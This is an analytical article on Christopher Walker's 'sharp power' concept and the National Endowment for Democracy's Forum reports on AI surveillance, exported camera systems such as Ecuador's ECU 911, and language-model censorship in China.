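# Christopher Walker and the National Endowment for Democracy's research on AI surveillance and digital authoritarianism

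## Christopher Walker, the Forum and the idea of sharp power

Christopher Walker is a policy analyst who studies how authoritarian governments exert influence beyond their borders. Until June 2025 he oversaw the International Forum for Democratic Studies (the Forum), the research arm of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED). NED is a Washington foundation that funds democracy groups abroad and gets nearly all of its money from the US Congress. In 2017 Walker and Jessica Ludwig, a colleague at the Forum, introduced the term "sharp power" for influence that works by censoring, manipulating or compromising independent institutions. He has since argued that digital technology, including AI, strengthens authoritarian rule. During his tenure the Forum published a series of reports on AI surveillance and data-driven censorship. Other people wrote the main reports, so their findings are not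 necessarily Walker's views.

### NED and its research arm

NED dates from 1983, when Congress passed the NED Act after President Ronald Reagan called for a worldwide effort to support the "infrastructure of democracy". It is legally a private nonprofit. It makes grants directly to groups abroad and funds four "core institutes", two of them loosely tied to the main American parties, one to business and one to the trade unions. NED's president, Damon Wilson (2025), said in *Declaration of Damon M. Wilson*, a sworn statement for a lawsuit, that about 95 percent of its funding comes from the annual congressional appropriation. Most of the rest comes from the State Department, and some from private gifts.

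Congress appropriated $315 million to NED for fiscal year 2024. By Wilson's account, $210.3 million of that followed a customary formula, with 55 percent split equally among the four institutes (about $29 million each) and 45 percent going to NED's own grants and running costs. The other $104.7 million also went to NED's grants. The State Department sets the money aside in a Treasury account, and NED requests it roughly twice a week as bills fall due, so a few weeks without payments can leave NED short of cash.

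Research is a small part of NED's work. NED's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records $271 million in grants across 1,552 projects in fiscal 2025, while research and development made up 2 percent of spending. NED established the Forum in 1994 to connect academic work on democracy with the people who practise it. The Forum publishes reports and commentary, organises public events, and runs workshops that are often private. In April 2024, it held a closed-door meeting on digital repression with two Stanford-based groups, according to NED's *About the Forum*. It also hosts the Reagan-Fascell fellowships, which bring activists, journalists and scholars to Washington for about five months, and organises an annual lecture named after the political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset.

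The Forum's formal link to the *Journal of Democracy*, a quarterly published since 1990, has loosened. An older NED description, *International Forum for Democratic Studies*, lists the journal as one of the Forum's initiatives, while the 2025 annual report lists the two side by side. Walker supervised the Forum and the journal, where he published his fullest statement on sharp power.

### Walker and his colleagues

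Walker spent 13 years at NED, first as the Forum's executive director and then, from 2016, as NED's vice-president for studies and analysis. He left at the end of June 2025 for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington research organisation, where he is also a vice-president. NED's *Saying “Farewell” to NED Vice-President Christopher Walker* traces his interest in authoritarian imitation to a 2013 *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with the political scientist Alexander Cooley. The essay was about "zombie election monitors", friendly observers whom governments such as Russia's and Belarus's recruited to approve sham elections.

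Because Walker oversaw the Forum for most of this time, it is easy to credit him with others' work. According to Democracy Digest's *Advancing or retarding democracy?*, Shanthi Kalathil was the Forum's director and Ludwig its research and conferences officer when the sharp power report came out. Beth Kerley, a historian by training, manages the Forum's research on emerging technology. She edited and contributed to its collections on smart cities, ground rules for AI and civic uses of AI, according to NED's *About the International Forum for Democratic Studies*. Kevin Sheives, who worked on China at the State Department, is the current director. Valentin Weber wrote *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, the Forum's best-known recent report on Chinese technology.

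### What soft power left out

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined "soft power" in 1990 for influence through attraction and persuasion, which he said rests on a country's culture, political values and foreign policies. In a January 2016 essay, which NED presented under the title *Authoritarianism Goes Global*, Walker began to argue against the way people used the term. He wrote that authoritarian governments were targeting elections and media in democracies and exporting corrupt practices through business ties. The term "sharp power" followed in December 2017. NED's *Sharp Power* (2017) opened by claiming that China and Russia had spent billions of dollars over a decade on media, exchanges, and cultural and educational programmes, and that observers in democracies had seen these efforts through the "familiar lens" of soft power.

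Walker (2018) gave the full argument in *What Is “Sharp Power”?*. He argued that journalists and officials had come to use "soft power" for anything that was not military. Experts, including Nye, then judged China and Russia to be bad at it, because a government that represses civil society also stifles the creativity that attracts foreigners. Walker objected to the easy inference that these governments therefore had little influence abroad, since a government can fail to make itself liked and still persuade a publisher to delete articles. He thought that reliance on Nye's framework had bred "analytical complacency" about this kind of influence.

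Sharp power, as Walker defines it, typically involves censorship, or manipulation meant "to sap the integrity of independent institutions". The adjective comes from the idea that such efforts "pierce, penetrate, or perforate" a country's political and information environment. They work because China and Russia can buy airtime, fund institutes and sponsor events in open societies while shutting out comparable activity at home. Walker considered culture, academia, media and publishing the most exposed. His cases include the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and Cambridge University Press. In 2014, the broadcaster agreed to drop news that Beijing disliked from its Mandarin service as part of a deal with a Chinese media group. In 2017, the publisher removed about 300 articles from a Chinese website under official pressure.

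Walker reports that the broadcaster reinstated its Chinese-language news within a year and that the press restored the articles after academics objected. He still calls sharp power "remarkably successful so far", though later in the same article he concedes that the results of these countries' global influence efforts are still unclear. He gives good evidence of attempts at influence and of particular concessions. For example, the publisher Springer Nature also blocked hundreds of articles in China, and he mentions no reversal there. His evidence of lasting damage to a democracy is much weaker.

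Walker did not mean soft and sharp power as opposites. One government can use both, and the same instrument can serve either. In an April 2026 interview, Democracy Paradox's *Christopher Walker Revisits Sharp Power*, he gave the example of an international broadcaster, which exerts soft power if it widens the range of views its audience hears, but not if it systematically pushes some views out. The test is therefore the effect and manner of the influence, not who owns the broadcaster. His interviewer, Justin Kempf, said the term "sharp power" had largely fallen out of favour since its early popularity. He also worried that lazy users would call everything a democracy does soft and everything an autocracy does sharp, and asked whether democracies use sharp power too.

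### The torn programmes in Braga

In that interview Walker gave the Confucius Institutes as an early example, one that involves no digital technology. The Chinese state has placed these centres for Chinese language and culture on foreign campuses since 2004. France and Germany fund similar bodies, but those usually operate outside the universities they work with. Confucius Institutes operate inside them, which in Walker's view gives Beijing leverage over what the host will discuss.

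In July 2014 the European Association for Chinese Studies held its conference in Braga, Portugal. A co-organiser at the University of Minho had applied for a grant from the Confucius China Studies Program, a Chinese funding scheme. The association's report, EACS (2014), quotes the application form, under which "the laws and decrees of both China and the host country" would regulate the conference. The application also listed the Chiang Ching-kuo Foundation, a Taiwanese body that regularly sponsors these conferences, as a co-sponsor, so the Chinese side had been told of the Taiwanese connection before anyone arrived.

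Xu Lin, the director of the Confucius Institute headquarters in Beijing, attended the conference and objected to a reference in the printed materials to a Taiwanese institute that called itself "national", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Academic flap turns up heat on China's Confucius Institutes*. She had her staff confiscate the programmes, which came back with pages missing. MCLC's *censorship at Chinese Studies meeting*, a post on a mailing list for scholars of Chinese literature, adds that the headquarters had funded the separate volume of abstracts but not the programme. It let the organisers hand out the abstracts once they had removed the page acknowledging Chinese support, on condition that they return the money.

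Walker's retelling is slightly inaccurate. He said that representatives of the local institute removed the pages and that the pages related to Taiwan. The order actually came from the head of the whole network, which makes the removal harder to dismiss as a junior employee's excess. However, two of the removed pages, 15 and 16, dealt with the Chinese grant scheme and local restaurants. The episode still fits his definition well, because a sponsor used its foothold at a foreign academic event to remove content that its government disliked. The censorship had limited effect. Scholars circulated photographs, and the association's president, Roger Greatrex (2014), replied in *Letter of Protest at Interference in EACS Conference in Portugal, July 2014* that no sponsor's support, however large, amounts to "ownership" of a conference.

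### The suspension of 2025

The Forum's own work stopped for a time in 2025 because of an interruption in NED's federal funding. NED received its last normal payment on 22 January, two days after President Trump signed an order on foreign aid. At the end of the month it submitted requests for a further $97.6 million. The payment system listed them as "approved" and then as "in transit", a status NED had never seen before, but the money did not come. Wilson maintained that the aid freeze did not cover NED's appropriation. The Forum released Weber's report on 11 February. Between that day and 14 February, NED told its grantees that it was suspending all active grants. By 1 March it had furloughed 62 percent of its staff.

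In a notice dated 27 February, the National Endowment for Democracy's Forum team announced that it would suspend activities as of 1 March, citing "the inability to access Congressionally appropriated funds". NED sued on 5 March. The government released about $97 million five days later but then withheld $95 million of that year's appropriation, and NED laid off 100 people, roughly 35 percent of its core workforce. On 11 August Judge Dabney Friedrich ordered the government to stop withholding the money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America* records new delays over the 2026 appropriation, again $315 million, and a government motion to dismiss the case, which was still pending in late October 2026.

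The Forum came back in stages:

| Date | Activity |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | New posts on the Forum's site, one of them the farewell to Walker |
| 17 July 2025 | NED discussion of how China uses large language models for repression |
| 18 September 2025 | Public event on censorship with speakers from Iran, Nicaragua and Tibet |
| 14 January 2026 | Lipset Lecture by the Venezuelan activist Leopoldo López |
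| 15 July 2026 | First new report, on Chinese and Russian influence |
| 10 September 2026 | Essay collection on fundamental freedoms |

The earliest sign of activity is thus from July 2025. The September event is the first in this sequence that the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) credits to the Forum by name, in *Breaking Through*. Full reports took much longer, and NED's list of them has a 17-month gap after Weber's. The Forum now also writes short pieces for a Substack newsletter, and NED is turning the Reagan-Fascell fellowships into what it calls a "democracy accelerator". Walker had left before most of this, so the Forum's current output is not his.

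### A publisher that also funds activists

NED publishes research on authoritarian governments and pays groups that oppose them. Critics have long judged NED by the source of its money. Roger Harris and John Perry, who write from the left, call it a regime-change tool that Congress created to rebrand covert CIA operations as democracy promotion, citing its grants to opposition groups in Venezuela, Nicaragua and Cuba. The Antiwar.com article *National Endowment for Democracy Confirms Its Funding Has Been Suspended* quotes the journalist James Bovard, who wrote in 2009 that NED assumes that whatever is good for the US government is good for democracy.

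In *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?*, Owen Kirby (2026) makes a different complaint. Kirby used to work at the International Republican Institute, one of the four core institutes. He thinks too much of a single appropriation now goes to Washington rents and executive salaries, and asks whether NED's structure still suits its purpose.

NED answers that it is independent in law and in practice. No government official appoints its board, applicants propose their own projects, and auditors have found nothing wrong with its accounts since 2012. Wilson told the court, "We do not impose democracy". When witnesses attacked NED at a House hearing in February 2025, it rejected their assertions "categorically and unequivocally".

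The lawsuit is better evidence of NED's relationship to the government than either side's slogans. In her opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*, Judge Friedrich noted that the NED Act bars the State Department from adding its own conditions to the grant. She found that officials had nonetheless withheld money because NED's work did not match "Administration priorities". The White House budget director had complained that NED's grantees called for prosecutions of the president's allies. If the administration could simply have directed NED, it would hardly have needed to withhold its money. This is evidence against the idea that NED is an arm of the executive, but NED still depends on Congress, and under the NED Act its work is meant to be consistent with "the broad concerns of United States national interests".

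These critics discuss grants, and none of them shows that a Forum report is wrong. NED's position more likely affects which subjects the Forum studies and whom it asks. China-related programmes are NED's largest area of investment, and its strategy for 2025 to 2030 names China's "digital authoritarianism" as something to challenge. Walker told NED's staff in his exit interview that the Forum had built its understanding of authoritarian influence with the help of "NED grantees, future grantees, and other experts". Such people often know more about repression than anyone else, and some also depend on NED for money.

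## Walker's case that technology strengthens authoritarian rule

Sharp power, as Walker first described it, worked mostly through publishers, broadcasters and universities. In January 2020, he and two colleagues from the Forum, Kalathil and Ludwig, applied the idea to technology in *The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power*. They thought that perhaps no other field would matter as much to how authoritarian influence affects democracy. They argued that technology made under unaccountable governments tends to favour unaccountable government, though they did not claim that China gives dictators a blueprint. They added that this technology now reaches countries of every kind, including democracies.

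### Why the internet did not open closed societies

Walker and colleagues argue that the internet has not favoured democracies over dictatorships in the way many people expected. That expectation echoed the political scientist Dankwart Rustow, who observed in 1990 that democracies were thriving on a growing flow of messages and goods, while dictatorships had trouble keeping it out. Walker and colleagues accept that the internet gave people in closed countries new ways to speak and organise. In their view, though, democracies failed to see that a government that has learned to censor and manipulate its own network can use the same skills on an open network abroad.

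China's domestic system combines control with convenience. People, especially the young, increasingly depend on the app WeChat for messaging, payments and much else in daily life. WeChat also restricts political content and requires some users to submit a face scan. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large volumes of data, lets the authorities use information from purchases, social media accounts and loyalty schemes as well as from cameras and spyware.

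Walker and colleagues then argue that Beijing and Moscow develop methods of control at home and apply them abroad. Their best example is the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, which became notorious for interfering in American elections but whose main task was to harass Putin's opponents inside Russia. The Chinese examples are less certain. In 2019, while China was blocking its own citizens from Wikipedia, the BBC counted more than a thousand slanted edits to the site's articles on sensitive Chinese subjects, but could not prove who had made them.

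Part of Walker's case concerns exported surveillance technology. Huawei sells "safe city" packages of cameras, networks and command centres for local authorities. Russian firms sell services modelled on SORM, a system that gives the Russian authorities copies of all internet traffic. Walker and colleagues worry about the conditions in which companies develop such products. Chinese technology firms generally receive state money or have strong incentives to cooperate with the authorities, and no independent civil society can press them to protect vulnerable people. If the buyer also has weak oversight, nobody asks what the limits of the monitoring should be.

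TikTok is the clearest case of a company exporting political rules with its product. Documents leaked in September 2019 showed that the Chinese-owned video app had told its moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square or Tibetan independence. The company replied that it had since replaced those instructions. The article has less evidence on surveillance. Huawei had safe-city projects in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, but the article reports no abuse in any of them.

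They also worry about where the data goes. When a Chinese firm with state links supplies facial recognition or translation software abroad, the party-state "may gain access" to the data the software processes. One major supplier belongs to a state-owned company that answers to the Communist Party's propaganda department. Foreign data could help Chinese developers improve tools that track public opinion or write automated comments. This is good evidence of a motive and a possible channel, but it does not show that any data was actually transferred.

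### Cybersovereignty and technical standards

Cybersovereignty is the principle that each state governs the internet within its own borders and may filter it, monitor it or shut it off. Walker and colleagues write that people once dismissed this as a dictator's fantasy. By 2020 Russia had passed a "sovereign internet law" that made it easier to block sites and cut connections, and technology executives almost took a divided internet for granted. In his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *China's Foreign Influence and Sharp Power Strategy*, Walker (2019) had already pointed out that authoritarian governments apply a double standard, claiming full control of the internet at home while treating everything beyond their borders as a legitimate target.

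International agreements can give the principle legal cover. Russia has proposed treaties that define "cybersecurity" to include control over information as well as protection against hackers. A government could use such a definition to present the removal of a post criticizing it as a security measure. By 2025 Walker was reporting that rights advocates feared Russia, China and their allies had written similar ideas into the UN Cybercrime Convention, which might lend legitimacy to vague laws against "fake news".

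Technical standards, the agreed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together, are a less visible part of the same contest. A standard that makes monitoring easy can spread that design to every network that follows it. Some standards come from open technical societies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, where anyone may take part. Others come from intergovernmental bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator, said at a Stanford event that China participates heavily in both and proposes standards with elements of surveillance, which it presents as safety features. He said China also tries to move work from the open societies to the UN bodies, where friendly governments can help it. His remarks are recorded in the Hoover Institution's *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic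 Digital Future* (2025). Neither the 2020 article nor Walker's 2025 testimony names a technical standard that has increased surveillance.

### Ecuador's ECU 911

Walker's main example of an exported system is ECU 911, Ecuador's emergency-response and camera network. Its official purpose was to unite the emergency services on a single platform. According to AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*, the state-owned China Development Bank lent the money in 2012. Huawei and CEIEC, a subsidiary of a large Chinese defence contractor, built the system. The Quito command centre opened that December, and the network grew to 16 regional centres and about 4,300 cameras.

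AidData, an American research group that tracks Chinese lending, thinks the $240 million came out of a larger loan from 2011. That loan required Ecuador's state oil company to sell at least 72,000 barrels a day to PetroChina, which paid the proceeds into an account at the lending bank. President Rafael Correa's government negotiated the ECU 911 deal without meaningful public debate, as Walker told two congressional committees in 2019, so civil society could not begin to examine the system until it was running.

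In April 2019 a *New York Times* investigation, which drew on the work of local civil society groups, found that Ecuador's intelligence agency also had access to the footage. Walker (2019), in *China's International Influence on Democracy*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there was evidence to suggest the system "is being used" to monitor activists and critics. Seven months later, he and his co-authors made the safer claim, writing only that the agency had access. Autonomia Digital, in *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026), goes further and reports that internal investigations revealed real-time tracking of opposition figures and journalists under Correa, but it does not identify those investigations.

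The ECU 911 case supports Walker on secrecy and on the misuse of a system meant for emergencies, but the agency that gained access was Ecuador's own. *The Weight of China in Ecuador*, an article in the US military magazine Diálogo Américas, offers only expert warnings about possible Chinese access to the data. Vila Seoane and Álvarez Velasco, in *The Chinese Surveillance State in Latin America*, studied one project in Ecuador and one in Argentina. They found that local and Chinese actors both shaped the systems, which had uses beyond surveillance. Governments chose Chinese suppliers because they were cheaper, not because the ruling party felt close to Beijing.

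The network has outlasted the government that bought it. Ecuador dissolved the intelligence agency, but President Daniel Noboa later ordered municipalities to give ECU 911 access to their own cameras. Primicias' *Cámaras de videovigilancia de los municipios serán controladas por el ECU 911* quotes the decree as limiting video surveillance to cases with signs of a crime. According to Autonomia Digital, the system had more than 6,600 cameras by 2021, and more than 17 percent of them stopped working from 2022 onwards, partly because US sanctions on CEIEC complicated repairs. A 2026 regulation requires impact assessments, limits on data retention and human oversight of algorithmic decisions. These rules will be hard to apply to closed Chinese software because outsiders cannot audit it. Ecuador's practical dependence on Chinese technology perhaps supports Walker's worry about exports better than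 any claim about values built into the cameras.

### Limits and remedies

Walker and his colleagues qualify their argument. They write that autocracies "cannot simply will into existence overseas replicas" of their surveillance states. A technology's effects depend on who uses it, on local safeguards, and on whether democracies defend their values in international bodies. Activists also find cheap ways to avoid surveillance, such as the face masks that protesters wore in Hong Kong.

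They also don't think that technology from democracies is automatically benign. Western researchers and companies, knowingly or not, supplied expertise and capital for the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But democracies debate technology publicly and have ways to hold its makers to account. People protested when a whistleblower revealed that Google was working on a censored search engine for China, and San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition without formal review, approval and public disclosure.

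These limits make the argument more believable but also harder to test. If a Chinese system does harm mainly where oversight is weak, weak oversight may explain most of the harm, and a government that bought its cameras elsewhere might behave the same way.

The article ends with four goals for democracies:

- Reinforce democratic principles. Universities, publishers, media and technology companies should act on the commitments to free expression that many of them already have in their charters.
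- Deepen unity, because Beijing and Moscow try to isolate countries and institutions and deal with them one at a time. The authors cite a joint statement against censorship that the Association of University Presses issued in 2018.
- Build independent expertise on authoritarian governments. In Australia, journalists, think tanks and academics had started a serious public debate about Chinese influence.
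- Meet the technology challenge by writing policies and norms deliberately, and by having civil society groups monitor imported systems, as they did in Ecuador.

The advice on technology is the least specific. For example, it does not include the contract safeguards a mayor would need to buy cameras responsibly.

Walker revised these proposals in October 2022. In *Rising to the Sharp Power Challenge* (2022), he warned that most societies were still dangerously unprepared. He summarised his five remedies in a blog post, *China's Sharp Power and its Threat to Democracy* (2022). The first now addressed secrecy, and the second addressed "elite capture", in which a foreign power wins over a country's leaders and uses them to influence its institutions. This order suits the Ecuadorian case, where the government had settled the deal before the public could discuss it. The last remedy addressed technology,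 and in it Walker called on democracies to agree on common standards that favour transparency and accountability. The post refers to "emerging technology" but does not mention AI.

### What Walker says about AI

Walker's remarks on AI are brief, and between 2019 and 2025 they shift from forecasts to descriptions of systems in use. In May 2019 he said that the Chinese government was increasingly using machine learning to combine censorship and surveillance into "comprehensive social management". He expected it to use AI to predict how individuals would behave and when people might act together. In June he added that Xinjiang served as an "incubator" for tools of repression that were spreading to the rest of China and having effects in Africa and Latin America.

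In February 2025, Walker told a commission advising Congress on China that Russia and Belarus used facial recognition to track down dissenters, and that Iran used it to find women who refused to wear the hijab (Walker, 2025, *China as the Keystone of a Global Network of Autocracies*). He reported that two Chinese firms, Hikvision and Dahua, held a third of the world market for surveillance cameras, and that more than eighty countries had Chinese AI surveillance systems. Those figures cover sales and presence, so they don't show how the police use the equipment.

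Walker's main new argument in this testimony is that a cycle ties autocracies together. Chinese companies help friendly governments keep control at home. Governments that come to rely on Chinese infrastructure then vote dependably with Beijing in international bodies, where China can push for rules that legitimise the same technology. This is why Walker calls China the "keystone" of the group. The idea is plausible, but he offers no voting records to show that buying Chinese equipment changes how a government votes.

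He extended the argument about standards to AI. China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and issued the Shanghai Declaration in 2024. Walker thinks China is using both to try to move decisions about AI into UN frameworks that give authoritarian states more weight. He also cited the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as an exporter of censorship, because its product suppressed content about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

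His claim about data became much firmer. In 2020 he and his co-authors wrote that the party-state "may" gain access to data from Chinese systems abroad. In 2025 he described it as "siphoning off" data from insecure cameras and translation tools, which it could use for blackmail, espionage or propaganda tailored to people's fears. He cited no new evidence for the stronger wording.

In April 2025 Walker introduced Valentin Weber's report at the Stanford event. According to the Hoover Institution's transcript, he conceded that China's techno-totalitarianism "may for now be unique", a caution similar to that of the 2020 article. He also warned of technologies that could break encryption and intrude on people's thoughts, but here he was presenting Weber's findings, not his own research.

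### Media and propaganda

Walker has written much more about media than about AI. *Discourse Power* (2023), his written testimony for the House committee on competition with China, dealt mainly with state broadcasters, undisclosed Chinese content on foreign radio stations and content-sharing deals in Africa. On AI, he made only a general forecast that it would let Beijing select and manipulate information on a larger scale. He proposed that democracies invest more in media. *The Persistent Threat of Sharp Power to Democracy*, an essay drawn from a book he co-edited, likewise added competition in global media to his 2022 list of remedies.

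In 2025 Walker said generative AI and virtual reality were likely to make propaganda more personal and persuasive. He cited estimates that put China's spending on media aimed at foreigners at $10 billion. The evidence for this part of his case is weaker than for surveillance. A camera network can help the police find people whether or not they believe the government, while propaganda has to change minds. Walker conceded in the 2023 testimony that the autocracies' attacks on democracy had effects "we still do not fully understand".

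Walker discussed media and alliances again in an April 2026 interview with Democracy Paradox, after he had moved to the Center for European Policy Analysis. AI did not come up. He advised against policies that push American allies towards China. He also said that the United States and other democracies still had a largely natural advantage in information and technology, if they organised themselves and kept investing.

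### How durable he thinks these governments are

That confidence fits his view of authoritarian resilience, the ability of undemocratic governments to adapt and stay in power. In 2019 Walker found the resilience of the leading autocracies striking, given the obvious flaws of their systems. Besides technology, he attributes it to factors including heavy spending on influence, access to open economies and, in the 2025 testimony, help from one another. Democracies contributed by being complacent, because they expected trade and engagement to bring reform.

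Walker told the commission that the combined power of these governments is "formidable" but "not invincible". He expects countries to do better in the long run if their businesses do not need the ruling party's favour and their journalists can expose dangers to the public. In 2026 he added that political monopoly restricts what China and Russia can achieve in media. He has not tried in these writings to separate the contribution of technology from that of the police, the party or economic growth. His examples are good evidence that authoritarian governments have learned to use digital tools, but they do not establish that those governments would be weaker without those tools.

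## What the Forum's reports say about AI surveillance and censorship

Outside researchers wrote the Forum's detailed reports on AI, and two of these give quite different pictures. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022) describes a world market in which democracies buy and sell alongside autocracies. Valentin Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025) concentrates on China and the systems it may export next. Walker played a supporting role, and Feldstein and his co-authors thank him and other Forum staff for help with editing and publication.

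### A market with many sellers

Feldstein is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research organisation. In 2019 he published an index of governments with AI surveillance tools, which he compiled from public sources and updated in 2022. It covers four kinds of tool: facial recognition, smart-city or safe-city systems, policing software that predicts crime or guides the police response, and software that monitors social media. He found such tools in 97 countries. V-Dem, an academic project that rates political systems, classed 52 of the 97 as democracies.

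Democracies were thus a slight majority of the known users. The index counts governments rather than cameras or the people filmed, so it doesn't show whether democracies watch people more closely. Democracies may also disclose more about what they buy.

Chinese companies were the leading suppliers, and state subsidies often allowed them to charge low prices. But firms from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, also sold widely, including to authoritarian clients. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei had contracts to build safe cities, the British arms maker BAE supplied equipment for intercepting internet traffic, and Japan's NEC provided facial recognition cameras. Pakistan bought an $18.5 million system for monitoring web traffic from Sandvine, a Canadian firm. European and American vendors also sold AI surveillance tools to China, and some of these reached an organisation in Xinjiang. Walker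 and his colleagues had admitted in 2020 that Western firms contributed to repression there. Feldstein sees such sales as an ordinary part of the market, since most governments avoid depending on one supplier or country.

### Why Feldstein worries most about swing states

The Forum calls countries that mix democratic and autocratic features "swing states". Feldstein picked 67 of them, using V-Dem's scores for electoral democracy and his own qualitative judgement. Of these, 44 already had AI surveillance tools, and 55 belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The group includes Ecuador and ranges from Jamaica and the Czech Republic, which both scored 0.81, to Serbia, which scored 0.34.

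Feldstein argues that the effect of surveillance technology depends on a country's institutions. In an established democracy, courts, privacy laws and the press can often restrain the police. A closed autocracy lacks those restraints, but it was already repressive before it acquired the technology. In a swing state, the government may have opponents it wants to track and courts too weak to stop it, so new tools could push the country further from democracy. Feldstein's earlier research had found a strong relationship between cuts in political liberties and later abuse of surveillance technology. Campaigners can also achieve the most in swing states, because they still have room to object.

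The evidence of abuse was patchy. Feldstein identifies worrying practices in India, Nigeria and Singapore. Indian police, for example, used facial recognition in sweeps of poor neighbourhoods where many Muslims lived. Elsewhere, he writes, patterns of abuse had either not emerged or not been documented. Some systems barely worked. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. People he quotes in the Philippines dismissed their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater". His claim about swing states is therefore a reasonable forecast based on weak institutions rather than a measurement of the technology's effects.

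### Two campaigns against secrecy

The 2022 report also includes two case studies by campaigners. One covers Argentina, which is not on Feldstein's list of swing states, and the other covers Serbia, which has the lowest score on that list.

In *Overcoming Obstacles to Surveillance Research*, Eduardo Ferreyra (2022) describes how hard it was for his group, the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC), to find out what surveillance technology Argentine authorities had bought. Some local governments refused information requests, citing trade secrets or public security, and others never replied. Argentina has a freedom of information law with penalties, but the courts are too slow for it to help. The manufacturers did not answer either, and they often sold through local suppliers, which hid their role.

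ADC learned more from a brochure in which NEC advertised the cameras, number-plate readers and facial recognition it had supplied to Tigre, a town near Buenos Aires. Journalists reported that the capital was using facial recognition software from a Russian company. Foreign pressure also worked at times, as when the government removed child suspects' data from a public database after Human Rights Watch wrote to the president. None of the suppliers Ferreyra names is Chinese, which is consistent with Feldstein's account of the market. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), whose subtitle refers to Argentina's "expanding policies and technologies of mass surveillance", suggests that the problem persists.

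In early 2019 Serbia's interior minister and police director announced 1,000 cameras for Belgrade, supplied by Huawei, that could recognise faces and number plates. Danilo Krivokapić (2022), in *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition*, explains how his group, the SHARE Foundation, found out about the project. Officials would not disclose its price, technical scope or safeguards, but Huawei had put a case study on its website with the technical details and the dates of its deals with the ministry. The company removed the page the day after SHARE publicised it.

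SHARE then asked residents to find the cameras, and their map differed greatly from the short official list. In late summer 2021, just before the public consultation on a draft police law closed, the group noticed that the law would have legalised mass biometric surveillance. It gathered objections from members of the European Parliament and human rights organisations, and the government withdrew the proposal within two days.

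The campaign seems to have delayed facial recognition, but it did not stop the cameras. RFE/RL (2022) reported that by November 2022 the government planned about 8,000 Huawei cameras across the country and said that facial recognition software was not yet in use. In SEE Check's *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights*, Krivokapić similarly said that Belgrade had more than a thousand cameras at 600 places and no recognition software. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade*, pressure from campaigners and an opinion from the data protection commissioner seem to have caused the delay. The delay is the best evidence in the 2022 report that local politics can change what an exported system does, but it is fragile evidence because the authorities could add the software to cameras already installed.

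### How a city brain works

Weber uses the term "data-centric authoritarianism" for rule that depends on collecting, combining and analysing data about the whole population. His clearest example is the city brain, an idea that dates from 2016. A city brain interprets the masses of data that an ordinary smart city produces, which otherwise often yield little insight.

Traffic cameras, energy meters and city records feed data into cloud servers. Algorithms combine the data and look for patterns, including departures from normal behaviour. The software then builds a "digital twin", a model of the city that shows pedestrians, vehicles, buildings and police units on a map in a command centre. It uses this model to advise the police where to send officers, and it can help them tell a protest they can ignore from one that threatens the regime. In Hangzhou the system also clears a path through traffic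 for police vehicles. Some tasks, particularly traffic control, can run automatically, but people still make most decisions about public security.

Much of this is useful to residents. The same system shortens emergency response times, and Chinese cities have used city brains to trace infections and to monitor river pollution and illegal gatherings. Weber worries that faster dispatch also gives protests less time to form. He does not give an example of police using a city brain to break up a protest, and his source for the Hangzhou traffic system is Alibaba, the company that built it. He also draws on a study of Chinese smart-city patents that he wrote with two colleagues. Patents are good evidence of what companies want to build but weak evidence of what police officers use.

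Still, Chinese local governments have probably made real progress. In *Double-Edged Sword*, an earlier report for the Forum, Samantha Hoffman (2021) found that they had not yet connected their systems. When Covid-19 broke out in early 2020, they struggled to combine data from different sources, and some private companies refused to share users' locations. Hoffman expected common technical standards to solve much of this. Four years later, Weber reported city brains in hundreds of Chinese cities, and "megalopolis brains" that cover whole urban regions such as the Yangtze delta.

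### From keywords to meaning

Weber also describes a change in censorship. Older filters look for banned words, so critics who avoid those words may get through. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can assess what a sentence means, so it could flag a post as angry or dissatisfied with the political system even if every word is permitted. It could also take over complicated moderation work from human censors.

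His evidence that censors already work this way is weaker than his evidence on cameras. He relies for automated moderation on a 2023 Freedom House report about governments that pushed platforms to use AI, and he says in a note that these tools may or may not involve language models. He also cites a November 2024 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which lists social media surveillance and "public opinion management" among China's public-sector uses of generative AI.

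Chatbots also cause trouble for censors because their answers are hard to predict. Chinese developers have responded by making them refuse some topics. Baidu's Ernie, for example, would not discuss Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Weber also repeats a point made by the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, that Chinese censors have deleted so much that engineers may have few examples left to teach a model what to delete. Weber saw the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 as a sign that Chinese companies were catching up despite such problems, which some analysts had thought would hold Chinese AI back.

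NED returned to the subject on 17 July 2025, about two weeks after Walker left, with an event advertised as *China Salon on Emergent Digital Repression* (2025). Beth Kerley of the Forum moderated. The speakers were Xiao Qiang, who founded the website China Digital Times to preserve censored material, and David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that works on technology and national security.

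The speakers argued that censorship now involves generating content as well as deleting it. Developers train Chinese models on data that omits sensitive topics and includes propaganda, so the models produce the government's version of events. The National Endowment for Democracy's summary calls this "generative censorship". Xiao thinks the party's aim is "semantic sovereignty", meaning control over what words mean as well as what people may read. The speakers added that AI-generated text from China is spreading across the internet, where foreign companies may train their models on it. They did not think control was total. The authorities tolerate some deviations when it suits them. VPNs, which people use to get around the national firewall, often work until the authorities cut them off at politically sensitive moments. The state has also compromised many of the VPNs in China, which lets it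 see what their users do.

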